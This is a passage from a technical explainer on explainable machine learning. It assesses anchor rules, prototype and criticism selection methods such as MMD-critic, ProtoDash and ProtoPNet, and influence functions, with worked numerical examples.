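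Narodytska and colleagues generated anchors for 300 random inputs from each of three datasets. The anchor algorithm reported an average precision above 0.99. The precision they found by counting inputs was lower by an average of 0.13 for the lending data, 0.25 for rearrest and 0.34 for income, so the income rules had an average precision of roughly 0.65. When they counted only inputs that differed from the original in at most half of the features outside the rule, the gaps shrank to 0.08, 0.21 and 0.20.

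Narodytska and colleagues conclude that the anchor algorithm's estimates are unrealistically high for several datasets. But their count weights every combination of features equally, whereas the algorithm takes the features outside the rule from real records. The gap therefore reflects both this change of distribution and any error in the algorithm's sampling, and the experiment does not separate the two. The change of distribution probably accounts for more of the gap, since anchors kept a precision of about 95% on real, unseen income and rearrest cases in the simulated-user tests, although those tests used different models. If so, the rules are reliable for people like those in the data and much less reliable for unusual combinations of features.

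The counts are themselves approximate. With the settings used, the counting program guarantees only an 80% probability that its answer is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count. Narodytska and colleagues rely on earlier tests in which the actual error was about 4%.

### What exact answers cost

On four of the five datasets, Ignatiev and colleagues needed less than half a second on average to check an anchor or to repair one that failed. On the fifth, the German credit data with 21 features, each repair took 8 seconds and finding the shortest possible explanation took 63 seconds, while the anchor algorithm took 0.4 seconds. Finding an explanation from which no condition can be dropped is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and finding the shortest one is believed to be harder still. Siala and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for decision lists, a type of model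 that many researchers consider readable without any explanation.

Counting is harder for neural networks. The networks in the counting experiment had about 25 neurons per layer, and their formulas had up to 75,000 variables and 290,000 clauses. The method also needs a logical description of all valid inputs, which may not exist for images. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) presents a more efficient counter, the first to work directly on binarised networks without the extra variables that a translation into standard logic requires. The counter adds random constraints that each cut the set of solutions roughly in half, counts the few that remain, and multiplies to estimate the total. It also comes with a program that checks certificates of the result. The networks still have to be binarised, and Yu and colleagues' 2026 anchors for a language model with 8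 billion parameters rely on sampling alone.

Exact explanations can also be long. A proven explanation for the German credit model has nine conditions on average and sometimes 15, which few applicants would find useful.

### Long rules and narrow rules

Anchors can become long when a prediction is close to the model's decision boundary. For example, one of Ribeiro and colleagues' rules for predicting income had nine conditions, including the man's race, age group and schooling. A reader learns little from such a rule except that the case is close to the boundary. They expect the same problem for very rare classes.

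A long rule is not a dependable sign that a prediction is uncertain. In *Interpretable machine learning for finding intermediate-mass black holes*, Pasquato, Trevisan and colleagues (2023) trained 1,000 boosted trees on simulated star clusters to predict which clusters contain an intermediate-mass black hole, then used anchors to explain the predictions for real clusters. For the cluster Pal 6, the model predicted a black hole with 99.98% confidence, yet the anchor used all six of the model's features and had a coverage of 1.9%. The anchor for NGC 6401, a prediction with 54% confidence, also used all six features and had the same coverage.

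A short rule can also cover few cases. The anchor for NGC 5986 had three conditions and an estimated precision of 1, but its coverage was 0.6%, equivalent to one cluster in the sample of 161. One anchor that Pasquato and colleagues list has a precision of only 0.87, well below the usual threshold of 0.95, and they note that sometimes no suitable anchor exists.

### Anchors that contradict each other

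Two anchors with different predictions can apply to the same case. In the lender's new market, "missed payment" is an anchor for refusal, and "low debt and a long time in the job" is an anchor for approval with a precision of 1. The applicant with all three features satisfies both.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that anchors could conflict but considered it unlikely, because anchors have high precision and their method for choosing a small set of anchors to describe a whole model favours rules that overlap little. If a conflict did occur, they would alert the user and perhaps raise the precision threshold.

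A short calculation supports the first reason. The model gives only one prediction for each input, so any input that satisfies two conflicting rules, *A* and *B*, is an exception to at least one of them. Exceptions make up at most 1 − τ of the inputs that each rule covers, where τ is the precision threshold. If both precisions are true shares of the same distribution, then

$$\mathrm{cov}(A \wedge B) \le (1-\tau)\,\bigl[\mathrm{cov}(A) + \mathrm{cov}(B)\bigr]$$

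With a threshold of 0.95, two conflicting anchors that each cover 10% of inputs can overlap on at most 1% of all inputs. In the lender's new market, the overlap is 0.5% of applicants.

Siala and colleagues tested the claim by rerunning the original experiments on the income, rearrest and lending data with four types of model. They generated anchors for every case in the validation sets and used a solver to search for conflicting pairs, meaning two anchors that predict different outcomes but can both apply to the same input. They found conflicting pairs for all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The share of pairs with different predictions that conflicted ranged from 0.25% for a random forest on the rearrest data to 9.38% for logistic regression on the lending data. The neural network for income had 597 anchors and 3,212 conflicting pairs.

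So conflicts between anchors are common, but a real person may seldom run into one. The solver checked whether any coherent input could satisfy both rules, where "coherent" means only that no feature has contradictory values, such as a length that is both 17 and over 30. Siala and colleagues did not count how many actual cases satisfied two conflicting rules, which is what the inequality limits. They also used all the anchors rather than a small selected set, so the second reason remains untested.

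They observe that models with better predictions tend to have fewer conflicts, and suggest that anchor quality depends on model quality. The lending results fit this poorly. Logistic regression and the random forest were almost equally accurate on new cases (83.5% and 83.6%), but 9.38% of pairs conflicted for logistic regression, compared with 1.18% for the random forest.

### What theory shows about anchors for text

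Experiments on complex models cannot show whether an anchor names the words that matter, because nobody knows which words those are. In *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) therefore analyse anchors mathematically on classifiers where the answer is known. These classifiers add up a score for each word and a constant *λ*<sub>0</sub>, and predict positive if the total is above zero. The score for word *j* is *λ<sub>j</sub>v<sub>j</sub>m<sub>j</sub>*, where *λ<sub>j</sub>* is its weight, *v<sub>j</sub>* its rarity and *m<sub>j</sub>* the number of times it occurs. The rule keeps *a<sub>j</sub>* of these occurrences, and the official code in effect deletes each of the others with probability one half.

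The total score of an altered document is then a sum of many random parts and roughly follows a bell curve. The precision of a rule is approximately the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds

$$L(A) = \frac{-\lambda_0 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \lambda_j v_j (m_j + a_j)}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_j \lambda_j^2 v_j^2 (m_j - a_j)}}$$

The numerator is the average score with its sign reversed, and the denominator is the spread. Adding a favourable word to the rule raises the average and reduces the spread, which increases precision. The search therefore takes the strongest words first. Lopardo and colleagues prove that, if the constant is not too negative, the search selects only words that push towards the prediction.

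This is reassuring, although the proof is weak for ordinary documents. Its upper bound on the approximation error is at least 7.15 divided by the square root of the number of distinct words. For a review with 51 distinct words or fewer, the bound is more than 1, which rules nothing out, and reaching 0.05 would take over 20,000 distinct words. For real reviews, the evidence comes from the experiments, in which anchors largely matched the predicted words. Lopardo and colleagues report that the results also hold when a language model replaces the missing words with plausible ones.

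### Different rules from one run to the next

The official code chooses randomly among short rules, so it can give different explanations for the same input. In an invented review of 16 words, ten words add 1 to the score and six subtract 1, with no constant. If the code deletes each word with a probability of one half, the prediction stays positive in 77% of the altered reviews. Fixing one favourable word raises this to 85%, fixing two to 91%, and fixing three to 95.4%. Any three of the ten will do, so there are 120 equally short and precise anchors. Two people who run the program on this review will probably get different explanations, both of them true.

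Real weights are not this even, but anchors also vary in practice. Guidotti and colleagues found low overlap between the anchors from repeated runs on the German credit data, for one type of model. A rule that changes from run to run is a poor basis for telling an applicant "the reason" for a decision.

### Reading a precision and a coverage

Lopardo and colleagues describe a restaurant review that a model classified as positive. The anchor is the four words "great", "not", "bad" and "fine", with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12. A reader can conclude that the model almost always still classifies the review as positive when the program alters only the other words, and that 12% of the inputs used to measure coverage contain all four anchor words.

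The 97% precision was measured on altered copies of this review, so it may not hold for other people's reviews containing these words unless they resemble those copies. The rule also doesn't show that the prediction depends on the word "great", since the model might give the same answer without it. Finally, precision measures only how often the model's predictions on the copies match its prediction for the original review, so a rule can have a precision of 97% even if the model is wrong about this review.

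The remaining 3% may also be concentrated in one group. In the lender's new market, "missed payment" has a precision of 0.99, but every exception is an applicant with low debt and a long time in the job, and the rule is wrong for everyone it covers in that group.

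## How are prototypes and criticisms chosen, and do they explain the model?

A reader cannot tell from a rule whether its exceptions all come from one group. Explanations by example show real cases, and criticisms in particular should reveal unusual groups.

This approach builds on case-based reasoning, a cycle in which a person or a program solves a new problem by retrieving the most similar past cases, reusing what worked in them, revising it where the new problem differs, and retaining the result (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, 2023). An archive of past cases is usually too large to read, so statisticians developed ways to pick a few that represent the rest. The k-medoids algorithm, which dates from 1987, groups the data into clusters and uses a real data point as the centre of each. *Prototype selection for interpretable classification* (Bien and Tibshirani,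 2012) treats the choice as a covering problem. The method draws a ball of fixed size around each possible prototype and looks for a small number of balls that contain most points of their own class and few of any other. Kim and colleagues added criticisms because people tend to over-generalise from typical examples.

### Choosing prototypes that match the data

MMD-critic, the method of Kim and colleagues, looks for prototypes whose distribution is as close as possible to that of the whole dataset. It compares examples with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two examples are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, which equals 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The gap between the two distributions is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For *n* examples and a set *S* of *m* prototypes, Kim and colleagues minimise its square:

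$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{n} k(x_i,x_j) \;-\; \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in S} k(x_i,x_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j\in S} k(x_i,x_j)$$

The first term, the average similarity between all pairs of examples, doesn't depend on the prototypes. The second term lowers the discrepancy when prototypes resemble many examples, and the third raises it when prototypes resemble each other. If every example were a prototype, the three terms would cancel and the discrepancy would be zero.

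A dataset of four numbers, 0, 1, 2 and 8, shows the calculation. With the kernel exp(−distance²), points one unit apart have a similarity of 0.368, points two units apart have 0.018, and 8 has almost no similarity to the others. The first term is 0.344.

| Point | Average similarity to the data | MMD² if it is the only prototype |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.347 | 0.651 |
| 1 | 0.434 | 0.476 |
| 2 | 0.347 | 0.651 |
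| 8 | 0.250 | 0.844 |

The first prototype is 1, which lies in the middle of the cluster. If the user wants two prototypes, MMD-critic keeps 1 and tries adding each of the other points. Adding 8 reduces MMD² to 0.160, while adding 0 or 2 reduces it only to 0.248 because both are similar to 1.

### Why choosing one at a time works

There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to pick 10 prototypes from 1,000 examples, but a greedy search, which adds the best single prototype at each step, evaluates fewer than 10,000 candidates. The score for a set of prototypes is how much it reduces MMD² compared with having no prototypes. Kim and colleagues justify the greedy search with the theorem behind the 63% guarantee for sets of anchors. The theorem applies if the score starts at 0, never falls when a prototype is added, and is submodular.

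Kim and colleagues prove these properties under strict conditions. If each example has a similarity of 1 to itself, the similarity between any two different examples must not exceed 1/(*n*³ + 2*n*² − 2*n* − 3). For four examples the limit is 1/85, or about 0.012, far below the similarity of 0.368 in the example. For 1,000 examples it is about one in a billion. With such a kernel, different examples have almost no similarity to each other, so all sets of the same size score almost equally and the choice hardly matters.

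The first step is also a problem because it lowers the score. In the example, MMD² rises from 0.344 with no prototypes to 0.476 with one, so the score falls from 0 to −0.132. A short calculation shows that the same happens in every dataset of four or more examples that meets the conditions. The 63% guarantee therefore doesn't hold as stated, although the greedy search can still work well. In the example it finds 1 and 8, and no other pair does better, though 0 and 2 do equally well.

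### Finding the criticisms

To find examples that the prototypes represent badly, MMD-critic uses the witness function. For any point *x*, it subtracts the average similarity to the prototypes from the average similarity to the data:

$$\mathrm{witness}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x,x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j\in S} k(x,x_j)$$

A positive value means the prototypes under-represent that region, and a negative value means they over-represent it. Criticisms are the non-prototype examples with the largest absolute values.

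| Point | Witness value if 1 is the only prototype | Witness value if 1 and 8 are prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.021 | 0.163 |
| 1 | −0.566 | −0.066 |
| 2 | −0.021 | 0.163 |
| 8 | 0.250 | −0.250 |

With 1 as the only prototype, the criticism is 8, which has a witness value of 0.25 because a quarter of the data lies there and no prototype is near it. The value at 1 is larger, but 1 is a prototype and so cannot be a criticism. Once 8 becomes the second prototype, it cannot be a criticism either. Its witness value then changes sign rather than dropping to zero, because half of the prototypes but only a quarter of the data now lie at 8.

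The same case can therefore be typical or untypical depending on how many prototypes the user asks for. Kim and colleagues leave choosing that number and better understanding the kernel to future work. The kernel can greatly affect which points are chosen. If the example used exp(−distance²/100), under which even 2 and 8 have a similarity of 0.70, the first prototype would be 2 and the criticism would be 1. The outlier, 8, would have the smallest witness value of the three remaining points.

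If the data contains several near-copies of one odd example, the largest witness values may all belong to them. MMD-critic therefore adds a diversity term, the logarithm of the determinant of the table of similarities among the chosen criticisms. For two criticisms with similarity *s*, the determinant is 1 − *s*². Two unrelated criticisms have a similarity of 0, so the term is log 1 = 0 and there is no penalty. Two points that lie 0.1 apart under the original kernel have a similarity of 0.99, and the term is about −3.9. A witness value cannot exceed 1 with this kernel, so two such near-copies can never score higher than two unrelated criticisms.

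### Testing prototypes as a classifier

Kim and colleagues measured the quality of the prototypes by using them to classify handwritten digits. They selected prototypes from the USPS dataset, then gave each new digit the label of its most similar prototype. Good prototypes should cover the different ways of writing each digit and so produce few errors.

Kim and colleagues tried two kernels. The global kernel ignores the labels, while the local kernel counts two digits as similar only if they have the same label. Because the label of a test digit isn't known in advance, they used the global kernel for all the test digits. They report that MMD-critic made about as many errors as k-medoids and Bien and Tibshirani's method, or fewer than they did. Choosing prototypes with the global kernel worked slightly better than with the local one. MMD-critic was particularly effective at choosing the first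 few prototypes, which is useful to a person who will only look at a few.

This test involves only the prototypes. A reviewer of the paper by Kim and colleagues objected that the criticism step looked like an algorithm for finding outliers, but the paper did not compare it with one. The evidence for criticisms is a small pilot study with people and examples that look sensible. For two dog breeds in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. A later method, *SPOT* (2021), supports the reviewer's reading. It selects prototypes by optimal transport, which measures the least movement needed to turn one distribution into another, and takes the points farthest from the prototypes as criticisms. On handwritten digits, these points were outliers of their class.

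### ProtoDash: weights, and prototypes for one case

MMD-critic weights every prototype equally, so prototype 8 has the same weight as prototype 1, even though 1 represents three of the four points. *ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017) gives each prototype a non-negative weight and chooses the weights that minimise the discrepancy.

ProtoDash first picks the example with the highest average similarity to the data. It then adds the remaining example that would improve the fit fastest if given a little weight, and readjusts all the weights. In the worked example, it picks 1 first, with a weight of 0.434. The rate of improvement is 0.25 for 8 and 0.187 for both 0 and 2, so it adds 8 next, with a weight of 0.25. MMD² falls to 0.093, compared with 0.160 for the same two prototypes with equal weights.

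The rate of improvement equals the witness function computed with weighted prototypes, so ProtoDash picks the most under-represented example as the next prototype. The witness value at 8 falls to nearly zero once 8 has its weight. Gurumoorthy and colleagues still report criticisms, which are the examples farthest from the prototypes or those with the least weight.

Weights also close the gap in the guarantee, because a prototype that would worsen the fit gets a weight of zero. The score is then no longer submodular, but Gurumoorthy and colleagues prove that it is weakly submodular, meaning that a ratio γ limits the benefit of later additions. A slower version, ProtoGreedy, reaches at least 1 − *e*<sup>−γ</sup> of the best score. ProtoDash multiplies the exponent by a factor of at most three quarters, so even with γ = 1 it guarantees no more than 53% of the best score. The factor is smaller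 when the data contains near-duplicates. In return, the method works with any symmetric positive definite kernel, a much broader class than MMD-critic allows. On data from a large retailer, ProtoDash was more than three times as fast as ProtoGreedy and almost as accurate.

ProtoDash can also choose prototypes from one dataset to represent another. Gurumoorthy and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits, choosing 200 prototypes from a pool of 1,500 images to match test sets with increasing shares of a single digit. When the test set contained only that digit, nearly all of ProtoDash's prototypes were images of it, while the sets from MMD-critic and k-medoids did not adapt. ProtoDash was slightly worse than k-medoids when all the digits were equally common.

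ProtoDash gives a local explanation when the dataset to represent is a single case. Suppose the case has the value 1.2 and the training data is again 0, 1, 2 and 8. The case's similarity is 0.961 to the point 1, 0.527 to 2 and 0.237 to 0. A search for the three nearest neighbours would return all three. ProtoDash picks 1 and then 2, with final weights of 0.89 and 0.20, and gives 0 no weight because 1 already represents that side of the case. For the refused loan applicant, it would return a few past applicants who together resemble her, with a weight for each.

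### The model is missing

None of these formulas includes the model. If the hypothetical lender replaced its rule with the second lender's weighted sum and kept the same files, MMD-critic would return the same prototypes and criticisms, and ProtoDash would give the applicant the same past cases. Poché and colleagues observe that most methods select prototypes without using the model, so the prototypes give an overview of the dataset.

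Gurumoorthy and colleagues ran similar experiments. In the retail test, they used prototypes as training data for a model of customer spending. In another, they selected prototypes from 40 health questionnaires without using a predictive model. They found that answers on early childhood best represented the answers on income, and took this to mean that early childhood most affects income. The method shows only that the two sets of answers have similar distributions. Others use ProtoDash to save computation. *An In-Depth Analysis of Data Reduction Methods for Sustainable Deep Learning* (2024) describes applying it to each class in turn to get a smaller training set.

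The simplest way to learn about a black-box model from the selected examples is to run it on them. A few hundred prototypes and criticisms are quick to check by hand, and a strange prediction on a criticism may expose a fault. Poché and colleagues list this as one way to add post-hoc interpretability. It shows the model's outputs on those examples but not what the outputs depend on. It can also miss faults, since the model may fail on inputs that look ordinary in the data.

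### Selecting with the model's own view of the data

A better reply is to use the model to determine which examples are similar. Each layer of a neural network turns the input into a new list of numbers, called a latent representation. The selection method can measure distances between these lists instead of between the original inputs.

Comparing points by the model's representation of them, instead of by their raw values, can change the explanation. Suppose a model converts each of the four points 0, 1, 2 and 8 into 1 if its value is above 1.5 and 0 otherwise, and predicts from that number alone. Then 0 and 1 become identical, as do 2 and 8. The prototypes 1 and 2 now represent the data perfectly, and the witness function is zero everywhere. The point 8 needs no criticism, because it has the same representation as the prototype 2.

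Kim and colleagues selected their dog pictures using a neural network's representation instead of raw pixels, but they did so to describe the pictures, not to explain the network. They planned to explore kernels that depend on the model as a way to evaluate it. DEEL's *MMDCritic*, part of the Xplique toolkit, now offers this option. The user selects a hidden layer of a network, and the software finds prototypes for the whole dataset in that layer's representation and returns those most relevant to a given input.

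Models other than neural networks can also supply a similarity measure. *Case-based Explainability for Random Forest* (2024) selects prototypes and "critics" using GAP, which measures the proximity of two cases from the forest's decision trees. The critics had much higher outlier scores than the prototypes, particularly on data about diabetes, blood alcohol and German credit. But the outlier score is calculated from proximities, so this mainly confirms that the method selects what it was designed to select. A stronger test would check whether the forest makes more mistakes on the critics.

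Prototypes can also be chosen using the model's predictions. If the local kernel of MMD-critic used predicted labels instead of recorded ones, the prototypes of "refused" would represent the people whom the model refuses, whatever happened to their loans. Models with different decisions could then have different prototypes, but models that reached the same decisions in different ways would have the same ones. For models that predict a number, such as a price, Poché and colleagues describe M-PEER, which uses both the training data and the model's output to look for prototypes that give accurate predictions, agree with the model and are easy to interpret.

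### Nearest neighbours in hidden layers

An explanation of one prediction can show the training examples closest to the input instead of prototypes. The choice of space in which to measure distance matters just as much here. According to Poché and colleagues, we learn about the data from distances between raw inputs, but little about how the model works. Caruana and colleagues proposed in 1999 to measure distance in the last hidden layer of a neural network. In deep k-nearest neighbours (2018), Papernot and McDaniel searched the latent representation of a convolutional network, the standard type for images. They used cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors regardless of their lengths.

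Kenny and Keane's method, COLE, uses feature scores to find neighbours. It calculates the scores for every training example and picks the examples whose scores are most similar to those of the case being explained. The model's predictions for these neighbours therefore appear to rest on similar grounds. For the refused applicant, COLE would favour other applicants who were refused mostly because of a missed payment, even if their incomes differed from hers. But COLE inherits any fault in the scores, and the two hypothetical lenders gave her identical scores for different reasons.

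Poché and colleagues point out further problems. Where the training data is sparse, the nearest example may be far away and have little to do with the case. The model may also make a different prediction for a neighbour, which would confuse an applicant who expected to see other refusals. No researcher has shown that one choice of space is best, and the nearest examples are not necessarily the most influential ones.

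Moving the comparison into the model creates another difficulty because the reader sees the neighbour but not the numbers the model used to match it. If the model explains its judgement of one red, round object by retrieving another, the reader may assume that the colour mattered when the model relied on the shape.

### Networks that classify by prototypes

The most radical reply to the objection is to build a model that uses prototypes to make its predictions, so that no explanation method has to be fitted afterwards. Li and colleagues published such a network in 2018. It compares a whole image with learned prototypes in a latent space, and a second network, the decoder, turns the prototypes into pictures. On natural photographs, the decoder failed to produce realistic pictures.

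Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, removed the decoder and compared parts of images instead of whole ones. Their network, ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), identifies a bird the way a birdwatcher might explain it: this head looks like the head of that species. They trained it on photographs of 200 bird species, with 10 prototypes for each, and it processes a photograph in three stages:

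- An ordinary convolutional network, which has already learned to recognise objects in ImageNet, converts the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid. Each of the 49 cells, or patches, contains a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers.
- The prototype layer stores 2,000 prototypes, each a list of the same length. It calculates the distance between each prototype and every patch, converts the distances to similarity scores, and keeps the highest score for each prototype.
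- A final layer multiplies the 2,000 scores by weights and adds them up for each species. The species with the highest total is the prediction.

For a patch *z* and a prototype *p*, the similarity score is

$$\log\frac{\|z-p\|^2+1}{\|z-p\|^2+\epsilon}$$

where ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the patch and the prototype are identical. In one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the prototype of that species' head scored 3.954 and the prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447. If ε is negligible, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

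The 49 scores for a prototype keep their positions in the grid, so ProtoPNet can enlarge them into a heat map that shows which part of the photograph matched. Some other networks also highlight the regions they attend to, but Chen and colleagues note that these networks cannot show which past cases those regions resemble.

### Training ProtoPNet

Training begins with all the layers except the last. Each prototype has a fixed weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other. With these weights, the two head prototypes would together add 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23 to the score for the clay-coloured sparrow and 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53 to the score for the Brewer's sparrow. The network minimises

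$$\text{classification error} + \lambda_1\,\mathrm{Clst} + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{Sep}$$

The cluster cost, Clst, is the average squared distance between each training image's best-matching patch and the nearest prototype of its own species. Reducing it pulls every image towards at least one of its species' prototypes. The separation cost, Sep, is the same quantity for the prototypes of all other species, with a minus sign, so reducing it pushes images away from those prototypes. Sep also discourages prototypes of features that several species share, such as a similar beak. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two costs.

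At this point a prototype is a list of numbers that may not correspond to any real picture. The next stage replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image of the same species, so the network can display the same patch that it uses in its calculation. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on how much this replacement can lower the correct species' score, provided that the prototypes move only a short distance. The last stage trains only the weights of the final layer, which is a convex problem, so any local optimum is also a global one. The three stages can be repeated.

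Chen and colleagues report that ProtoPNet's accuracy was comparable to that of the same convolutional network without prototypes, on both the birds and a dataset of cars. By combining several ProtoPNets, they matched some of the best deep models. But for the birds, they trained and tested the network on photographs they had cropped to the bird, using the outlines supplied with the dataset. Combining networks also multiplies the number of prototypes a reader would have to inspect. A lender that already has a black-box model cannot use ProtoPNet to explain it and would have to replace the model.

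### Similar to the network, different to people

ProtoPNet's explanation is faithful in one sense, because the similarity scores determine the prediction. But a reader also assumes that a high score means two patches look alike. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that this assumption can fail because similarity in the latent space is not the same as similarity between images. They call the difference a semantic gap.

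Two experiments tested ProtoPNet, one with noise designed to mislead the network and the other with the artefacts that JPEG compression leaves in images. Both the noise and the artefacts could distort the prototype comparisons and produce incoherent decisions. The JPEG result is more worrying in practice, because the noise requires a deliberate attack, whereas image collections are full of compressed files and most people would not expect compression to affect how a network recognises a bird.

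ProtoPNet's design makes such failures possible. The cluster and separation costs depend on distances between lists of numbers, not on what people see. If compression artefacts help separate two species in the training data, the network can include them in a prototype whose displayed patch still shows a wing. The heat map is also less exact than it looks. Each of the 49 cells corresponds to a 32 × 32 pixel square, but the convolutional layers also feed it information from outside that square.

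Nauta and colleagues had already addressed part of the problem in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020). Their method changes one characteristic of an image at a time, such as its hue or shape, and records how much each prototype's similarity score changes. If the score drops sharply when the hue changes, the match depended on colour. This resolves the ambiguity of the red, round object, but only for the characteristics tested. Compression artefacts, for example, would not appear in the explanation unless the method also varied them.

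Later designs changed the network itself. In ProtoTree, each node of a decision tree contains a prototype, and an image takes a branch depending on how similar it is to that prototype. Poché and colleagues consider the tree an easy global explanation, and a reader can follow one prediction along a single path instead of weighing 2,000 scores. However, the tree still measures similarity in the latent space. *This Looks Better than That* (2024), which presents a successor called ProtoPNeXt, cites several other designs. ProtoPShare lets classes share prototypes. PIP-Net aims for patches that people find intuitive, and *This Looks Like Those* shows each concept through several pictures, so it is easier to guess what the pictures have in common.

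Prototypes are also being used again to explain existing networks. *TraNCE* (2025) breaks a trained convolutional network's internal activations down into vectors that represent recurring concepts, such as an eye or a mouth. It then uses MMD-critic to choose training images in which those concepts are prominent. The lender wouldn't have to replace its model to use this method, and the prototypes depend on the model as well as the data. However, the choice of images still relies on similarity inside the network, so the semantic gap that Hoffmann and colleagues found in ProtoPNet could affect these prototypes too.

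## How are the training examples behind a prediction identified?

A prototype or near neighbour can resemble the refused applicant without having affected her refusal. To find the examples that did affect it, an investigator has to work out how the prediction would change if a given example were missing from the training data. With leave-one-out retraining, a lender with 10,000 past loans would have to train 10,000 more models, which would take over a year at an hour each.

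Statisticians faced the same problem with much smaller models. Least squares, the usual way to fit a line to data, minimises the squared errors, so one extreme observation can pull the line arbitrarily far from the rest. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces the study of influence to the search for such outliers in linear regression, including R. Dennis Cook's work of 1977. A 1972 Bell Laboratories memorandum by Jaeckel had already introduced a related method, the infinitesimal jackknife, which slightly changes an observation's weight instead of deleting it. Cook and Sanford Weisberg developed the approach further in 1980 and 1982, on problems as small as 24 observations and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang took their formula from this work and found a way to calculate it for much larger models.

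### Deriving the influence formula

The formula uses three quantities. The loss *L*(*z*, *θ*) measures how badly a model with parameters *θ* does on an example *z*. The gradient of the loss, ∇*L*, lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. The Hessian, *H*, is a table of the loss's second derivatives, which measure its curvature, or how fast the gradient changes as the parameters change.

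Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over the *n* training examples:

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta)$$

At the minimum, the gradient of *R* is zero. Now give one example *z* a little extra weight ε. The minimum moves by a small amount Δ, and at the new minimum the total gradient is zero again:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta+\Delta) + \varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta+\Delta) = 0$$

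For a small move, the first term is roughly its old value, which was zero, plus *H*Δ. In the second term, the move changes the gradient only by an amount proportional to ε times Δ, which is small enough to ignore. This leaves $H\Delta + \varepsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta) \approx 0$, or

$$\Delta \approx -\varepsilon\, H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Each example has a weight of 1/*n* in the average, so removing *z* corresponds to ε = −1/*n*. Multiplying the resulting move by the gradient of the loss on a test case gives the predicted change in that loss:

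$$L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

An example was helpful if the result is positive, because the loss would rise without it, and harmful if the result is negative. Koh and Liang define influence as the effect of adding weight to an example, which has the opposite sign.

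Badly fitted examples have more influence because their training gradient is large. The inverse Hessian, *H*⁻¹, measures how freely the parameters can move in a given direction before the loss on the other examples rises. Koh and Liang confirmed that both parts matter, using a classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s. When they left out the training loss, the formula overestimated the influence of many images. Without the Hessian, every 7 in the training data appeared to help the model classify a test image of a 7, although many did harm.

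### An example with four numbers

Suppose the model is a single number *θ*, trained on the values 1, 2, 3 and 10 with the loss ½(*x* − *θ*)². The best estimate is the mean, 4. The gradient for a training value *x* is 4 − *x*, and the Hessian is 1. For a test value of 1, the loss is 4.5 and the gradient is 3. Removing *x* should therefore change the test loss by ¼ × 3 × (4 − *x*).

| Removed value | New estimate | Predicted change in test loss | Actual change |
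|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | −4.5 | −4.0 |
| 1 | 5 | +2.25 | +3.5 |
| 2 | 4.67 | +1.5 | +2.22 |
| 3 | 4.33 | +0.75 | +1.06 |

The formula ranks the four values correctly, with the outlier first, but it gets the sizes of their effects wrong for two reasons. First, the Hessian still includes the removed value's curvature, so the formula underestimates how far the estimate moves. Removing the 10 moves it by 2, not the predicted 1.5. This error shrinks as the dataset grows and would be about 0.1% with 1,000 values. Second, the formula treats the test loss as a straight line, although it curves upwards. The two errors partly cancel when the 10 is removed and add up when the 1 is removed.

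The approximation becomes less accurate when more examples are removed. The predicted changes in loss for removing 10 and 1 add up to −2.25, but removing both changes the loss by −3.375. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2020) adds a second-order term to the formula because simple sums can be inaccurate for large groups of examples.

### Avoiding the inverse of the Hessian

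The Hessian has one row and one column for every parameter, so a network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Such a matrix is hard to store and even harder to invert, because the work of inverting it grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

Koh and Liang avoid building the matrix by using a technique, published by Barak Pearlmutter in 1994, that calculates the product of the Hessian and any list of numbers *v*. The product *Hv* is the rate at which the gradient changes when the parameters move in the direction *v*, and computing it takes about as long as computing one gradient.

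Two procedures use such products to compute *H*⁻¹*v*. The first, conjugate gradients, searches for the list *t* that minimises ½*t*ᵀ*Ht* − *v*ᵀ*t*, which is exactly *H*⁻¹*v*. Each step needs only one product, *Ht*, but computing it requires going through all the training examples, so the method is slow on large datasets.

The second procedure starts with *v* as its estimate and repeatedly replaces the current estimate *u* with *v* + *u* − *Hu*. If *H* were the single number 0.5 and *v* were 3, the estimates would be 3, 4.5, 5.25 and 5.625, approaching the correct answer of 6. Each step can use the Hessian of one randomly chosen example instead of the average over all training examples. This makes the step fast but noisy, so Koh and Liang average several runs. In one test with 55,000 training images, they used 10 runs of 5,000 steps and got accurate estimates without using every image.

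Either procedure runs only once per test case, with the test gradient as *v*. Computing each training example's influence then takes one gradient and one dot product.

### What Koh and Liang found

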